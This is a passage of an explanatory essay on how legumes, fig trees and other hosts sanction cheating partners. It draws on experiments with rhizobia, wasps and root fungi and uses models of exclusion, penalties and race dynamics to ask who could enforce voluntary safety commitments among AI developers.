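West and colleagues concluded that rhizobia will evolve to fix appreciable amounts of nitrogen only if plants send more resources to the nodules that fix more, or keep those nodules alive for longer. Adding one term to the earlier formula shows why this works. Let p be the fraction of the extra carbon that the plant returns to the nodule that earned it, with the rest shared equally. A working strain then gets back b[p + (1 − p)/n], and working pays when

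p + (1 − p)/n > c/b.

The table uses the same illustrative values as before, b = 10 and c = 3.

| Strains sharing the plant (n) | Value of p above which working pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 7% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 29% |

The required p never rises above c/b, which is 30 percent here, however many strains share the plant. A plant that rewards strains according to how much nitrogen they fix can therefore host a hundred strains almost as safely as ten.

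In a second paper the same year, West, Kiers and colleagues modelled whether sanctions also benefit the plant. They found that sanctions can, because the carbon a plant withholds from a nodule that isn't fixing nitrogen is available for one that is.

### Making good bacteria idle

Comparing a strain that fixes nitrogen well with one that fixes little or none is not enough to show that legumes penalise the poor fixer. The poor fixer may leave few descendants because it is sickly, or because the mutation that stopped nitrogen fixation also slowed its growth, and either could look like punishment even if the plant had done nothing.

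In 2003, Kiers, Robert Rousseau, West and R. Ford Denison gave soybeans a single, normally cooperative strain and almost stopped it from fixing nitrogen by changing the air around the roots. They replaced the nitrogen, which makes up about four-fifths of ordinary air, with argon, an inert gas, and left the oxygen at 20 percent. Only about 0.03 percent nitrogen remained, and they estimated that fixation fell to about 1 percent of its normal rate. The bacteria in argon and in air had the same genes, so a hidden weakness in one strain could not explain a difference between them. The researchers changed the gas only after nodules had formed, which ruled out any effect of partner choice at entry.

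They ran the test at three scales.

| Scale | What received argon | Replicates | When they counted the bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plants | All the roots of one plant in each pair | 11 pairs | Three months after planting |
| Half root systems | One half of each plant's roots | 12 plants | After five weeks |
| Single nodules | One of two equal-sized nodules on a plant | 6 experiments | After ten days |

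At every scale, the bacteria in argon had about half the reproductive success of those in air. About twice as many rhizobia from the working nodules ended up in the surrounding sand or water as from the nodules in argon. Rhizobia that had fixed nitrogen also survived better during five months in sterile sand.

The whole-plant test is the least convincing of these by itself, because a soybean without nitrogen grows poorly and may have little carbon for any of its bacteria. The tests on half root systems and single nodules avoid this problem because the same plant fed both groups of bacteria. The plant put more into the productive group, whose nodules were heavier. In the half-root test, the roots on that side were heavier too.

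A calculation by Kiers and colleagues suggests that the plant limited the bacteria in argon, rather than a shortage of nitrogen for their own growth. Even at 1 percent of the normal rate, the bacteroids in a single nodule would have fixed enough nitrogen to quadruple their numbers during the ten days. Nodules also import nitrogen from the rest of the plant.

The plant probably punished the bacteria by cutting their oxygen supply. Rhizobia in a nodule need oxygen to respire, and the plant controls how easily it passes through the nodule's outer layers. Within 48 hours of the switch to argon, these layers had become less permeable and the oxygen level inside had dropped. If the plant had instead starved the bacteria of carbon, they would have used less oxygen, so the level should have risen.

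Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) describe a drawback of the argon method in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* The enzyme that fixes nitrogen keeps consuming energy when there is no nitrogen, and makes hydrogen instead. The soybean bacteria therefore used much of the energy that fixing nitrogen takes, without supplying any to the plant. A real cheater would save that energy and could use it to reproduce. The experiment shows that soybeans impose a large penalty, but it can't show that the penalty exceeds what a real cheater gains.

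### Penalties that depend on the alternatives

The bacteria in those soybeans had almost completely stopped fixing nitrogen. A strain that still fixes some is a harder case, because the plant benefits from feeding it unless a better strain is available.

In *Conditional sanctioning in a legume-Rhizobium mutualism*, Westhoek, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested peas with a normal strain, a mutant that fixed no nitrogen, and an intermediate strain that fixed about 30 percent as much as the normal one. Apart from these differences and their markers, the strains were genetically alike. When the intermediate strain shared a plant with the normal strain, its nodules stayed small and white, and their carbon supply fell before any difference in size appeared. When it shared a plant with the non-fixing mutant, the pea did not penalise it, although it was equally productive in both cases. This is called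 conditional sanctioning because the plant penalises a mediocre partner only when a better one is available.

Underwood and colleagues repeated the pairings and, after 28 days, crushed the five largest nodules of each type on each plant. They counted the cells with a flow cytometer, a machine that measures cells one at a time. The intermediate strain had fewer bacteroids when paired with the normal strain than when paired with the non-fixing one. Its undifferentiated bacteria, which can still reproduce, were also smaller, a sign of starvation. A week later, the plant cells in the penalised nodules had lost their round shape, while those in the unpenalised nodules still looked healthy.

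The number of undifferentiated bacteria, however, had not fallen at 28 days. The 2021 study also found no fall at 28 days, but it found a collapse by day 56. Anyone who counted only living, reproducing bacteria at four weeks would have concluded that peas do not sanction mediocre strains.

*Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* added an intermediate strain to test how small a shortfall in nitrogen fixation a pea can detect. The strain was reported to fix 67 percent as much nitrogen as the normal one, but this study measured 43 percent. The researchers compared the size of each strain's nodules when it had a plant to itself and when it shared one.

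| Strain in the nodule | Other strain on the plant | Nodules smaller than when alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% or 43% | No |
| 67% | 100% | Yes |
| 67% | 43% | No |
| 43% | 100% | Yes |
| 43% | 67% | Yes |

The strain that fixed 67 percent as much nitrogen as the normal strain lost out to it, but was safe beside the strain that fixed 43 percent. A cheater that held back only 5 percent might go undetected, but nobody tested so small a difference.

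The same researchers tested whether a poor strain could avoid the penalty by growing apart from better ones. They divided each pea's roots between two pots, with the normal strain in one and the intermediate strain in the other. The intermediate nodules were just as stunted as when both strains grew in both pots. The plant evidently compares nodules across its whole root system, so a nodule gains nothing from having poor neighbours.

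Bacteria that fix an intermediate amount of nitrogen benefit when more of the plant's nodules contain bacteria like them. When the researchers varied the share of intermediate bacteria in the mixture from one-tenth to nine-tenths, the intermediate nodules grew larger as they became more common. Where they made up nearly all the nodules, they approached the size of the normal strain's nodules. This is probably because a pea plant that starved most of its nodules would run short of nitrogen.

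A coalition that judged each member against the others would have the same weakness. If most members let their safety work decline at the same time, none of them would stand out, and the coalition could hardly penalise them all without losing its purpose.

### Cheaters that share a nodule

This assumes that each nodule holds one strain. Nodules sometimes hold two, and studies have found rates of mixed nodules above 20 percent. The two strains occupy separate plant cells, often in distinct sectors of the nodule, so a plant could in principle cut off one and spare the other.

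Underwood and colleagues found that peas do not penalise a non-fixing strain separately when it shares a nodule with a fixing one. They examined 21 nodules that contained both the normal strain and a non-fixing mutant. The two strains had similar numbers of bacteroids, and their undifferentiated bacteria were about the same size. When a mixed nodule began to break down, plant cells burst whichever strain they contained. The plant had treated each mixed nodule as a single supplier of intermediate quality, and these nodules contained fewer bacteroids than nodules with only the normal strain but more than nodules with only the mutant.

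To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a nodule full of fixers releases 100 descendants into the soil, a nodule full of cheaters releases 50, and a nodule divided equally between them releases 75. If the two strains split the 75 evenly, each gets 37.5. In half of a nodule shared with its own strain, the cheater would have got 25 and the fixer 50. Sharing a nodule with a fixer therefore raises the cheater's return by half and lowers the fixer's by a quarter. The cheater still does worse than a fixer that shares with other fixers, but the sanction now penalises the cheater less and also harms the fixer.

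The real split may be less even. At 28 days, non-fixing bacteria outnumbered fixing ones within the mixed nodules, and Underwood and colleagues could not establish why. They still think that non-fixing bacteria gain little from sharing a nodule with fixing ones, because the plant penalises any nodule in which non-fixing bacteria take up much of the room. Their counts from mixed nodules stop before the stage at which bacterial numbers collapse in penalised nodules, so it is still unknown how many descendants each type ultimately leaves.

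Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) draw a distinction that applies well beyond peas, between sanctions on a whole module, such as a nodule or a fruit, and sanctions on each partner inside it. The two are the same when each module has one occupant. When several partners share a module, a cheater can partly escape a penalty on the module by relying on the others' work, so the host does better if it can sanction individuals.

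Some legumes may be able to penalise bacteria cell by cell. In *Lotus japonicus*, one of its wild relatives and the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, researchers have seen plant cells that housed a poor strain age before their neighbours. A study of soybean, however, found no chemical difference between cells housing fixing and non-fixing bacteria. Peas in particular might lack this ability because their bacteroids die without descendants anyway, so starving the cells they occupy would not directly harm the bacteria that carry on the strain.

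The question remains open even for peas. Wendlandt, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Friends and Foes*, found that a fixing strain occupied 39 percent more area in mixed pea nodules than a non-fixing one. Their strains came from the same parent as Underwood's, but they used a different mutant, which cannot import dicarboxylates, the main carbon supply in a nodule. The mutant can live on other carbon compounds, and earlier work found it at normal densities in nodules. Still, a strain with impaired feeding might occupy less area even if the plant did not penalise it, an ambiguity that the argon experiments avoided.

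Area is also hard to measure. In their 2017 experiment, Westhoek and colleagues tried to estimate how much of each mixed nodule the fixing strain filled, but they got 31 percent with one marker gene and 75 percent with the other, so they abandoned the method. Wendlandt and colleagues used fluorescent labels, swapped the colours between strains and allowed for the difference in their analysis, which makes their figure more trustworthy. The two groups measured different things in different mutants. Counting both strains at a later stage would help a lot to settle the question.

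### What happens inside a penalised nodule

Evidence suggested that soybeans penalise bacteria that stop fixing nitrogen by restricting their oxygen, and that peas do so by restricting their carbon. Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, found a broader shutdown in barrel medic, a small relative of alfalfa widely used in legume research.

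Researchers shut nodules down in three ways. Some plants received mutant bacteria that could not fix nitrogen, some had normal bacteria in air whose nitrogen had been replaced with argon, and some had normal bacteria and a heavy dose of nitrogen fertiliser. The fertiliser treatment controlled for nitrogen shortage, which changes a plant's chemistry on its own. Plants with idle bacteria are short of nitrogen, while heavily fertilised plants have plenty but still suppress their nodules. Changes that appeared in all three treatments therefore probably result from the shutdown rather than the shortage.

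Nodules in all three groups were pale because they had lost leghaemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in a nodule and turns it pink. They also contained less sugar and less succinate, one of the dicarboxylates that feed bacteroids, though the drop in succinate under argon was not statistically significant. Nodules with the mutant kept starch that a working nodule would break down for fuel. The plant seems to have kept this carbon in its own stores, even though bacteria in the same nodule could have used it.

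Chen and colleagues also found that 176 plant proteins that are normally more abundant in nodules than in roots became scarcer in penalised nodules. Another 117 showed the opposite pattern, including many that plants use against disease. A legume must suppress its usual defences against bacteria to house rhizobia, and those defences returned in the penalised nodules, so part of the sanction may be that the plant stops suppressing them. The bacteria made more of the proteins that they use when living free in the soil.

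The study does not establish which of these changes reduces the bacteria's reproduction. Many bacteria in the mutant's nodules were still alive after three weeks. Each plant also had only one kind of nodule, so the experiment can't show how a plant compares good nodules with bad ones.

That comparison is the least understood step. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules* proposes that the pea senses its overall nitrogen status and then compares each nodule's output with it. Underwood and colleagues suggest several proteins that might link the two, including one that increases production of malate, another of the bacteroids' foods, but they call these ideas speculation. Some biologists doubt that any of this evolved as punishment, though a bacterium that loses its supplies is worse off either way.

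### Mediocre strains, fertiliser and pests

A strain that fixes slightly less nitrogen than it could may threaten the mutualism more than one that fixes none, because the complete cheater is easy to detect. It therefore matters whether plants can vary the severity of their sanctions. In a later soybean experiment, Kiers, Rousseau and Denison set the nitrogen supply so that rhizobia fixed about 1, 17, 33, 50 or 100 percent of their potential. The bacteria's reproductive success rose with the amount they fixed, which suggests that soybeans adjust the penalty to the shortfall.

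Oono and colleagues got a less clear result with common beans. The less efficient partner in their experiment was a normal strain that stores some of its carbon as PHB, a fatty reserve that helps rhizobia survive and reproduce. The other was a mutant that cannot make PHB and fixes more nitrogen for the carbon it respires. Each of the 60 plants had one strain on each half of its roots and received no nitrate, a little or a lot.

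Without nitrate, the hoarding strain's nodules averaged 3.1 milligrams and the more efficient strain's averaged 4.3, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. With the most nitrate, the averages were 1.6 and 1.9, and the gap had effectively disappeared. Fertiliser had therefore weakened the sanction as measured by nodule size, but it had also cut the hoarding strain's reserve by about half, from 0.17 to 0.08 picograms per cell. Whether fertiliser helps or hurts mediocre bacteria depends on how much nodule size matters to their survival relative to the reserve, which nobody knows.

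Unlike peas, the beans also failed to sanction conditionally. Without nitrate, the hoarding strain had slightly larger nodules when it shared a plant with the better strain than when it had the plant to itself. Oono and colleagues suspect that the beans were too short of nitrogen to be selective, because the better strain was slow to form nodules and common bean is among the poorest nitrogen fixers of all legumes. These plants may therefore have had no adequate outside option. In soybean, by contrast, added nitrate made the sanctions more severe.

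Sanctions may also compete with a plant's other needs. Wendlandt and colleagues put five or seven aphids on six-week-old peas for three days and examined the roots about two weeks later. The peas still discriminated between nodules, as those of the fixing strain averaged twice the area of those of the non-fixing strain and were larger in every aphid treatment. But in nodules containing both strains, the fixing strain's advantage disappeared on plants that had had aphids. A built-in weakness of the non-fixing strain would not obviously disappear because of aphids on the shoot, so this result strengthens the case that the plant caused at least some of the advantage.

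Some of the aphids carried a virus. Among the 20 plants in this analysis, those that discriminated more strictly inside mixed nodules had accumulated more of the virus. This fits a trade-off between penalising bacteria and fighting disease, but the researchers did not control how strictly each plant discriminated, and they acknowledge that the virus could have affected discrimination or discrimination could have affected the virus.

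### Missing sanctions and surviving cheaters

Not every test for sanctions has found them. *Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction* describes a test in which soybeans received a normal strain and a mutant that could form nodules equally well but fixed no nitrogen. The mutant suffered no penalty, as measured by the number of living rhizobia in the nodules.

This contradicts the argon experiments on the same crop, and the disagreement is hard to explain. Timing could explain it in peas, where the number of reproducing bacteria falls late, but it is less persuasive for soybeans, since Kiers and colleagues saw a difference after only ten days. The energy that the mutant saved is a better explanation, because unlike the bacteria in argon, it had no working enzyme to run. If the plant's penalty and the mutant's savings were about equal, the two strains would end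 up with similar numbers even though the sanction was real. That would give the theory little support, because a sanction that only cancels the gain from cheating leaves cheaters as successful as other bacteria.

Oono and colleagues cite another exception, from barrel medic. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, a 2020 review, states that legumes can form more and larger nodules with preferred strains, but that it is less clear whether they actively penalise poor ones. The more recent pea experiments have made the case for penalties much stronger, but they come largely from one laboratory, one variety of pea and one family of bacterial strains, so it would be rash to assume that every legume behaves the same way.

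Strains that fix little or no nitrogen are common in some fields, which is hard to explain if sanctions halve a cheater's reproduction in every generation. If cheaters started as half of the population and left half as many descendants as fixers each time, their share would fall to a third after one generation, a fifth after two and about 3 percent after five.

*Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* (Denison, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2007) considers several possible reasons why cheaters survive. Genetic fingerprints showed that nodules on wild-growing annual lupins often held more than one strain, so many cheaters may share their penalty with fixers. Some rhizobia interfere with ethylene, a plant signalling hormone, and these accumulated more resources in their nodules whether or not the plant benefited. Rhizobia must also escape into the soil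 and avoid being eaten before they can infect another root, so their numbers inside a nodule may be a poor guide to how many descendants get that far.

The finding that peas relax their sanctions when poor strains fill most of the nodules adds another reason, perhaps the most troubling, because it means poor strains can stay dominant once they are common. Farmers who add a good strain to a field full of poor ones may see it fail, because it gets into too few nodules for the plants to starve the rest. The same study speculates that runaway exploitation could help explain why some plant lineages have lost the ability to form nodules.

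The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020) describes how Batstone and colleagues grew rhizobia on five lines of barrel medic and tracked which bacteria prospered. The more beneficial starting strain spread rapidly on all five lines, including those that seemed less selective. This shows that legumes can improve the bacteria around them, at least in a controlled setting. It is weaker evidence for sanctions, because the more beneficial strain may also have been better at entering roots.

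### Fig trees and their wasps

None of the legume studies compares many host species to see whether harsher sanctions go with less cheating. Fig trees allow that comparison. A fig is a hollow cluster of flowers, and a female wasp crawls inside to lay her eggs in some of them. In many species, she first collects pollen in pouches on her body, then spends time and energy placing it on the flowers. In others, the pollen sticks to her body, and pollination takes almost no time or energy.

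Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, studied six pairs of fig and wasp species, some with active pollination and some with passive. As *Punishment important in plant-pollinator relationship* (2010) explains, Jandér enclosed unpollinated figs in mesh bags and let in a single wasp, either with or without pollen. In the species whose wasps actively pollinate, trees often dropped the figs that had received no pollen, which killed the young wasps inside. In the species with passive pollination, trees did not sanction wasps without pollen. A penalty would make little difference there, because a wasp saves nothing by leaving the pollen behind.

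Jandér and Herre then looked for wasps without pollen in natural populations. They found them only among species that pollinate actively. These cheaters were more common where the tree's sanctions were weaker, as Jandér says in Gizmodo's *How fig trees kill cheating wasps*.

This correlation comes from a handful of species, and other differences between them might explain it. But its direction suggests that sanctions keep cheating down. If frequent cheating had merely led trees to evolve harsher sanctions, the species with the harshest sanctions should have had the most cheaters, but they had the fewest.

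Sanctions can harm some of a wasp's offspring more than others. *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism* (2014) found that in another species, *Ficus racemosa*, whether a tree dropped a fig depended on both pollen and the number of wasps. In figs without pollen, daughters fared worse than sons from soon after the eggs were laid. This reduces what a cheating mother could gain by producing extra daughters.

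Jandér put only one wasp in each bagged fig, which tested sanctions under the conditions where a tree can target them best. In the forest, several wasps may enter the same fig. If one brings no pollen but the others do, the tree is unlikely to drop the fig, and the cheater's young can survive because the other wasps pollinated it.

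## Who could play the host's part among AI developers

Legumes and fig trees can penalise cheaters because they control something their partners need. AI developers have no single host, so the comparison works only if some other party can do what the plant does. The argument from legumes to safety coalitions has five premises:

1. Some party controls a resource that a cheater needs.
2. That party can tell how much each partner contributes.
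3. Withholding the resource saves that party more than it costs.
4. The cheater cannot get an equally good supply elsewhere.
5. A better partner is available.

If all five conditions hold, cheaters gain nothing by cheating, and whoever penalises them benefits from doing so. A pea plant comes close to meeting all five. It controls the carbon supply to its nodules, compares them, and can redirect carbon from a poor nodule to one that fixes more nitrogen. The bacteria cannot leave to feed elsewhere, and the plant does not penalise a mediocre strain when it has no better one.

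The easiest premise to accept about AI developers is that they need some resource. A frontier developer needs computing power, capital, customers and permission to operate, and other parties control each of these.

A developer's contribution to safety is harder to observe than a nodule's contribution to a plant. The plant can detect how much nitrogen it receives from a nodule, but safety work delivers nothing comparable. A carefully tested model may behave the same as a carelessly tested one for months.

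The weakest premise is that the host saves resources by cutting off a bad partner. A plant penalises idle bacteria because it needs the nitrogen they should have produced, and an idle nodule uses the plant's resources and gives nothing back. Most parties that could cut off an AI developer are buying or selling something other than safety. A careless developer, for example, can pay its cloud bills as promptly as a careful one.

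Developers can also often change cloud companies or find another investor. By contrast, Hammerstein and Noë describe acacia ants that are tied to their host because they have lost the ability to digest sucrose, and the tree feeds them nectar that contains almost none. On the host's side, a dissatisfied customer may easily find another developer, but a coalition that expels a member is still affected by the models that member builds.

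### What a member risks and what a punisher gains

A member keeps a commitment if

p × L > c,

where c is the cost of keeping it, p is the chance that somebody detects a breach, and L is the loss from the penalty. Here c is a net figure, which includes the commercial ground lost to rivals and subtracts the member's own share of the safety benefit.

Suppose that delaying a model for further tests costs a developer $60 million. This figure and the others in this example are invented.

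| Chance of detection (p) | Penalty needed (L), more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | $67 million |
| 50% | $120 million |
| 20% | $300 million |
| 5% | $1.2 billion |

If coalition membership is worth $20 million to a developer, the threat of expulsion cannot enforce a commitment that costs more than that, even when detection is certain. With a 20 percent chance of detection, it can enforce only commitments that cost less than $4 million. The Frontier Model Forum's modest fees show only that membership is worth at least what its paying members pay.

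*Trust or Check?* (2026) models AI developers and their users and finds a similar condition. Even if users monitor developers at first, unsafe development spreads when complying costs more than the expected consequences of being caught.

The punisher acts only if its gain from punishing, G, exceeds its loss, k. Suppose a nodule returns nitrogen worth 1 to the plant for carbon that would return 8 in a better nodule. Moving the carbon gives G = 7, so the plant benefits if k is less than 7.

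Suppose one of a coalition's six members breaks a commitment. Restoring compliance would be worth 2 to each of the other five, but whichever of them led the effort to penalise the violator would lose 3 in legal fees and damaged relations. The five together would gain a net 7, but the leader would lose a net 1, so each would rather another member led. Leaving the burden of punishing cheaters to others is called second-order free riding.

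Sharing the cost equally would reduce it to 0.6 each and leave all five better off, but someone would have to make them share it. Expulsion can also reduce the gain, because the coalition loses the member's fees and information about threats, and a developer with no membership to protect may drop its other commitments too. The coalition may therefore have the least reason to expel the members whose conduct matters most.

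### When exclusion pays for itself

Exclusion can avoid second-order free riding if those who exclude a cheater get its share. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) compares this kind of exclusion with ordinary fines. In its main example, five players can each pay 1 into a pot. The game triples the pot and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 0.6 of its own payment. Each player is therefore 0.4 better off paying nothing, although each would gain 2 if all five paid. In the model, players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

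Suppose a player can fine each free rider 0.5 but loses 0.03 per fine. A lone punisher among free riders loses 0.4 on its contribution and 0.12 from imposing fines, so punishment cannot spread from a single punisher. By the model's formulas, punishers can displace free riders only once they make up about a quarter of the population.

Fines also fail later, because contributors who never fine anyone save the 0.03 each time a free rider appears and so slowly replace the punishers. Once punishers fall below a fifth of the population, free riders can return and take over.

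Exclusion reverses both results. A lone contributor that excludes four free riders keeps the whole tripled pot of 3 and comes out 2 ahead, before counting the cost of exclusion. It profits if excluding each free rider costs less than 0.5. Sasaki and Uchida give the general threshold as (r − 1)c/(n − 1), where r is the multiplier, c the contribution and n the group's size. If exclusion never fails, excluders need to be only about 4.5 percent of the population to keep free riders from returning. They also tend to earn more than contributors who exclude nobody, as long as excluders are not too common and a few free riders keep appearing.

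When people divide a pot, expelling one of them leaves more for the others. A coalition's shared information is a club good, so members can keep it from outsiders, but expelling a member does not leave more of it for the rest. A lower risk of catastrophe is not a club good, because the expelled developer benefits from it too. Expulsion from a safety coalition is therefore more like a fine that is costly to impose.

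A coalition could offer something divisible, such as access to a fixed pool of computing power. Its members would then gain by expelling a rival, and they would gain just as much if the rival had done nothing wrong. In the model, however, excluders target only free riders.

The model also assumes that players can detect free riders with little or no loss to their own payoffs. If monitoring lowers excluders' payoffs, contributors who neither monitor nor exclude do better than excluders, and full cooperation is no longer stable. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) models monitoring as a permanent deduction from excluders' payoffs and finds that cooperation rises and falls in cycles.

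A shared enforcement body may help if everyone has to pay for it. *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2017) compared players who exclude cheaters themselves with players who contribute to a common pool that excludes cheaters for them. Individual excluders did better, but the pool did better when players who failed to support exclusion could also be excluded. The Frontier Model Forum already requires every member to pay, so it could fund enforcement this way, though its members would still have to agree to use it against a fellow member.

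### Candidates outside the coalition

Rivals have weak reasons to punish each other, so other parties may be better placed to act as host.

| Possible host | What it can withhold | What it can see | Its own reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Membership, shared information, reputation | What members disclose | Weak, because each member prefers that others act |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Computing power | Orders, usage and payments | Weak, because they lose a buyer |
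| Large customers | Revenue | How the product behaves | Avoiding harm to their own business |
| Insurers | Cover | What the policy lets them inspect | Avoiding claims, up to the policy's limit |
| Investors | Capital | Accounts and sometimes board papers | Protecting their stake, which delay can also harm |
| Governments | Market access, contracts, permission to operate | What the law lets them demand | Protecting the public |

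The coalition can learn little about its members unless they agree to be inspected. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI companies write their own voluntary commitments, choose how to evaluate themselves and revise the terms unilaterally. They do not have to justify their safety decisions to any forum. The same paper notes that several companies have delayed or restricted models because of their own tests, so developers sometimes restrain themselves even without a host.

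Cloud and chip suppliers control computing power, the closest equivalent to the carbon a host plant supplies. Their incentive to withhold it depends on demand. If chips are scarce, a supplier that cuts off a developer paying 100 might sell the same computing power to another buyer for 95 and lose only 5. If the chips would then stand idle, the supplier loses nearly all of the 100. Suppliers therefore lose less by penalising a developer during a shortage, much as a pea plant can penalise a mediocre bacterial strain when a better one is available.

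Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power while competing with some AI developers and owning stakes in others. Any of them could use safety as an excuse to harm a rival, or overlook carelessness at a company it partly owns. They can measure a customer's computing use more easily than they can judge the quality of its safety tests.

A supplier could strengthen its position by keeping a developer from buying elsewhere. *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* (Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues, 2016) models organisms that restrict their partners' direct access to resources, which gets them better terms of trade. In the model, restriction could preserve cooperation that would otherwise collapse, but it could also leave the restricted partner worse off. A cloud company with an exclusive contract would have the same motive to restrict a developer, and could use its power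 to charge more without asking for any safety work.

This leverage may not last, because a developer that depends on one supplier today may have its own data centres in five years. Mohseni draws on a result from the theory of conflict, that others can't rely on a party that is gaining power to honour an agreement later, when it could insist on a better one. A supplier that wants lasting commitments would therefore need to secure them early.

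Customers can leave a developer, but each usually accounts for a small part of its revenue. *Trust or Check?* found that when monitoring becomes too expensive, users either stop adopting AI or keep adopting unsafe systems. Journalists can lower that cost by investigating on everyone's behalf. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) found that this can sustain safe development unless reporting is too unreliable or either reporting or safety costs too much. In its model, users stop checking once most products are safe, and unsafe products then spread until good reporting becomes valuable again.

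Insurers resemble the plant more closely because they pay when things go wrong. They can also make inspection a condition of cover. But they have no direct financial stake in losses above the policy's limit. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. An insurer liable for at most $500 million expects to lose only $5 million, so it has little reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident. A developer can also go without cover unless the law or its customers require it.

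Investors may see a company's accounts and board papers, but delay costs them money too. An investor with equal stakes in two rivals loses less from delay at one of them, because business that moves to the other stays in the investor's portfolio. Such an investor might welcome restraint at both companies, but it might equally welcome less price competition.

Governments meet the premises best. They can compel disclosure, and a developer cannot easily replace a large national market. They also represent many of the people who would be harmed. Hammerstein and Noë point out that no other species has institutions as powerful as human law for enforcing agreements. A government can therefore make a voluntary promise binding and, unlike a plant, does not need to profit from the penalty.

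Officials still have to find enforcement worthwhile. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models regulators who spend resources to punish unsafe developers and receive a reward when they catch one. These regulators also benefit when people adopt AI, for example through taxes on sales. A real government may have the same conflict of interest, and it may also fear that penalizing domestic developers will help foreign ones.

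### A signal that partners cannot fake

A willing host also needs something reliable to monitor. Sharp and Foster (2022), in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, modelled hosts such as humans, whose gut bacteria compete for thousands of generations within one host lifetime. Mutual benefit could not sustain cooperation there, because strains that devoted fewer resources to helping the host grew faster. Cooperation recovered when hosts could evolve ways to favour helpful strains.

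Hosts in the model evolved control most readily when strains had many generations to compete inside them. With few generations, control evolved only when the strains were fairly diverse. Control also needed a continuing supply of uncooperative strains. Without new arrivals, control made every strain cooperate, and it then harmed hosts more than it helped them. Hosts then lost it, and cooperation collapsed.

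The condition most relevant to AI is that symbionts must not be able to fake the trait the host monitors. When Sharp and Foster let bacteria keep that trait while helping less, both the host's control and cooperation quickly disappeared.

One trait that is hard to fake is the flagellum, a whip-like tail that lets some bacteria swim to the gut wall, where they can do harm. The vertebrate immune system detects flagella with a receptor called TLR5, which binds to a part of the tail that bacteria can hardly change without losing the ability to swim. Among 1,535 strains from 11 species, only one had a mutation that changed any of the four positions most important for detection. The stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* escapes TLR5, but it needed several further changes to keep its flagella working.

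A developer can easily fake a published safety policy by keeping the document and cutting the work behind it. A host would do better to monitor something that a developer could not produce without doing the work. The model also suggests that long periods of good behavior put enforcement at risk. If inspection keeps every developer behaving well for several years, its budget may start to look wasteful.

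### Root fungi and trade without a single host

Several partial hosts might together play the host's part, which none could play alone. The closest biological case is the trade between plants and arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which grow into roots and supply phosphorus in exchange for sugars and fats. One plant usually houses several fungi, and *Mycorrhizal fungi control phosphorus value in trade symbiosis with host roots* stresses that many plants and many fungi trade at once.

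In *Reciprocal Rewards Stabilize Cooperation in the Mycorrhizal Symbiosis* (2011), Toby Kiers and colleagues varied how much each side contributed. Plants sent more carbohydrate to the fungi that gave them more nutrients, and fungi sent more nutrients to the roots that gave them more carbohydrate. Discover contrasted this with legumes, which can starve their rhizobia without risking retaliation. Alastair Fitter, a biologist who was not involved, told The Scientist that the widely accepted view that the plant controls the partnership was wrong.

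Later experiments partly support the idea. In *Options of partners improve carbon for phosphorus trade*, Argüello, O'Brien and colleagues (2016) divided plants' roots between two fungi, one more cooperative than the other. The less cooperative fungi supplied more phosphorus when the plant also hosted another fungal species. A plant with an alternative can thus get more from a poor partner without dropping it.

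Biologists disagree about how widespread reciprocal rewards are and whether they amount to sanctions. *Digging Deeper*, a review of a different group of root fungi, describes an experiment in which pine root tips with more nitrogen received more carbon, even when they had no fungus. The plant may simply send carbon wherever it finds nitrogen, which would look like a reward when a fungus supplied the nitrogen.

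Korai, Korai and colleagues (2026), in *From invitation to eviction*, set a strict standard for sanctions: researchers must show that fungi contribute different amounts, that the plant treats them differently for that reason, and that the poorer contributor therefore grows or reproduces less. They conclude that nobody has yet adequately shown that plants judge individual points of exchange by performance. A plant routinely breaks down the structures through which it trades with a fungus, and a fungus that loses one remains connected elsewhere.

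AI developers trade in a similar network, with several clouds, investors and groups of customers. A developer could survive losing one of them, which would be like losing a single point of exchange in a fungal network. The evidence from fungi also concerns goods that each partner uses itself. Suppliers and customers would reward safety only if enough of them wanted it for their own sake, or if a law or an insurer gave them a reason to.

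### Voluntary commitments in models of an AI race

If no outside organisation takes the host's part, developers could agree to police one another. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two teams. A safe team spends resources on precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out its own winnings.

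With s = 1.5 and a 60 percent chance of disaster, the payoffs are roughly as follows, in shares of the prize per round. They are adjusted for how soon the race ends and exclude the small income earned along the way.

| Own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each team does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, although both would prefer 0.5 to 0.3. The model has three regions.

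| Chance of disaster | With s = 1.5 | What is best for the teams together | What evolves without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/s | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Between the two thresholds | 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

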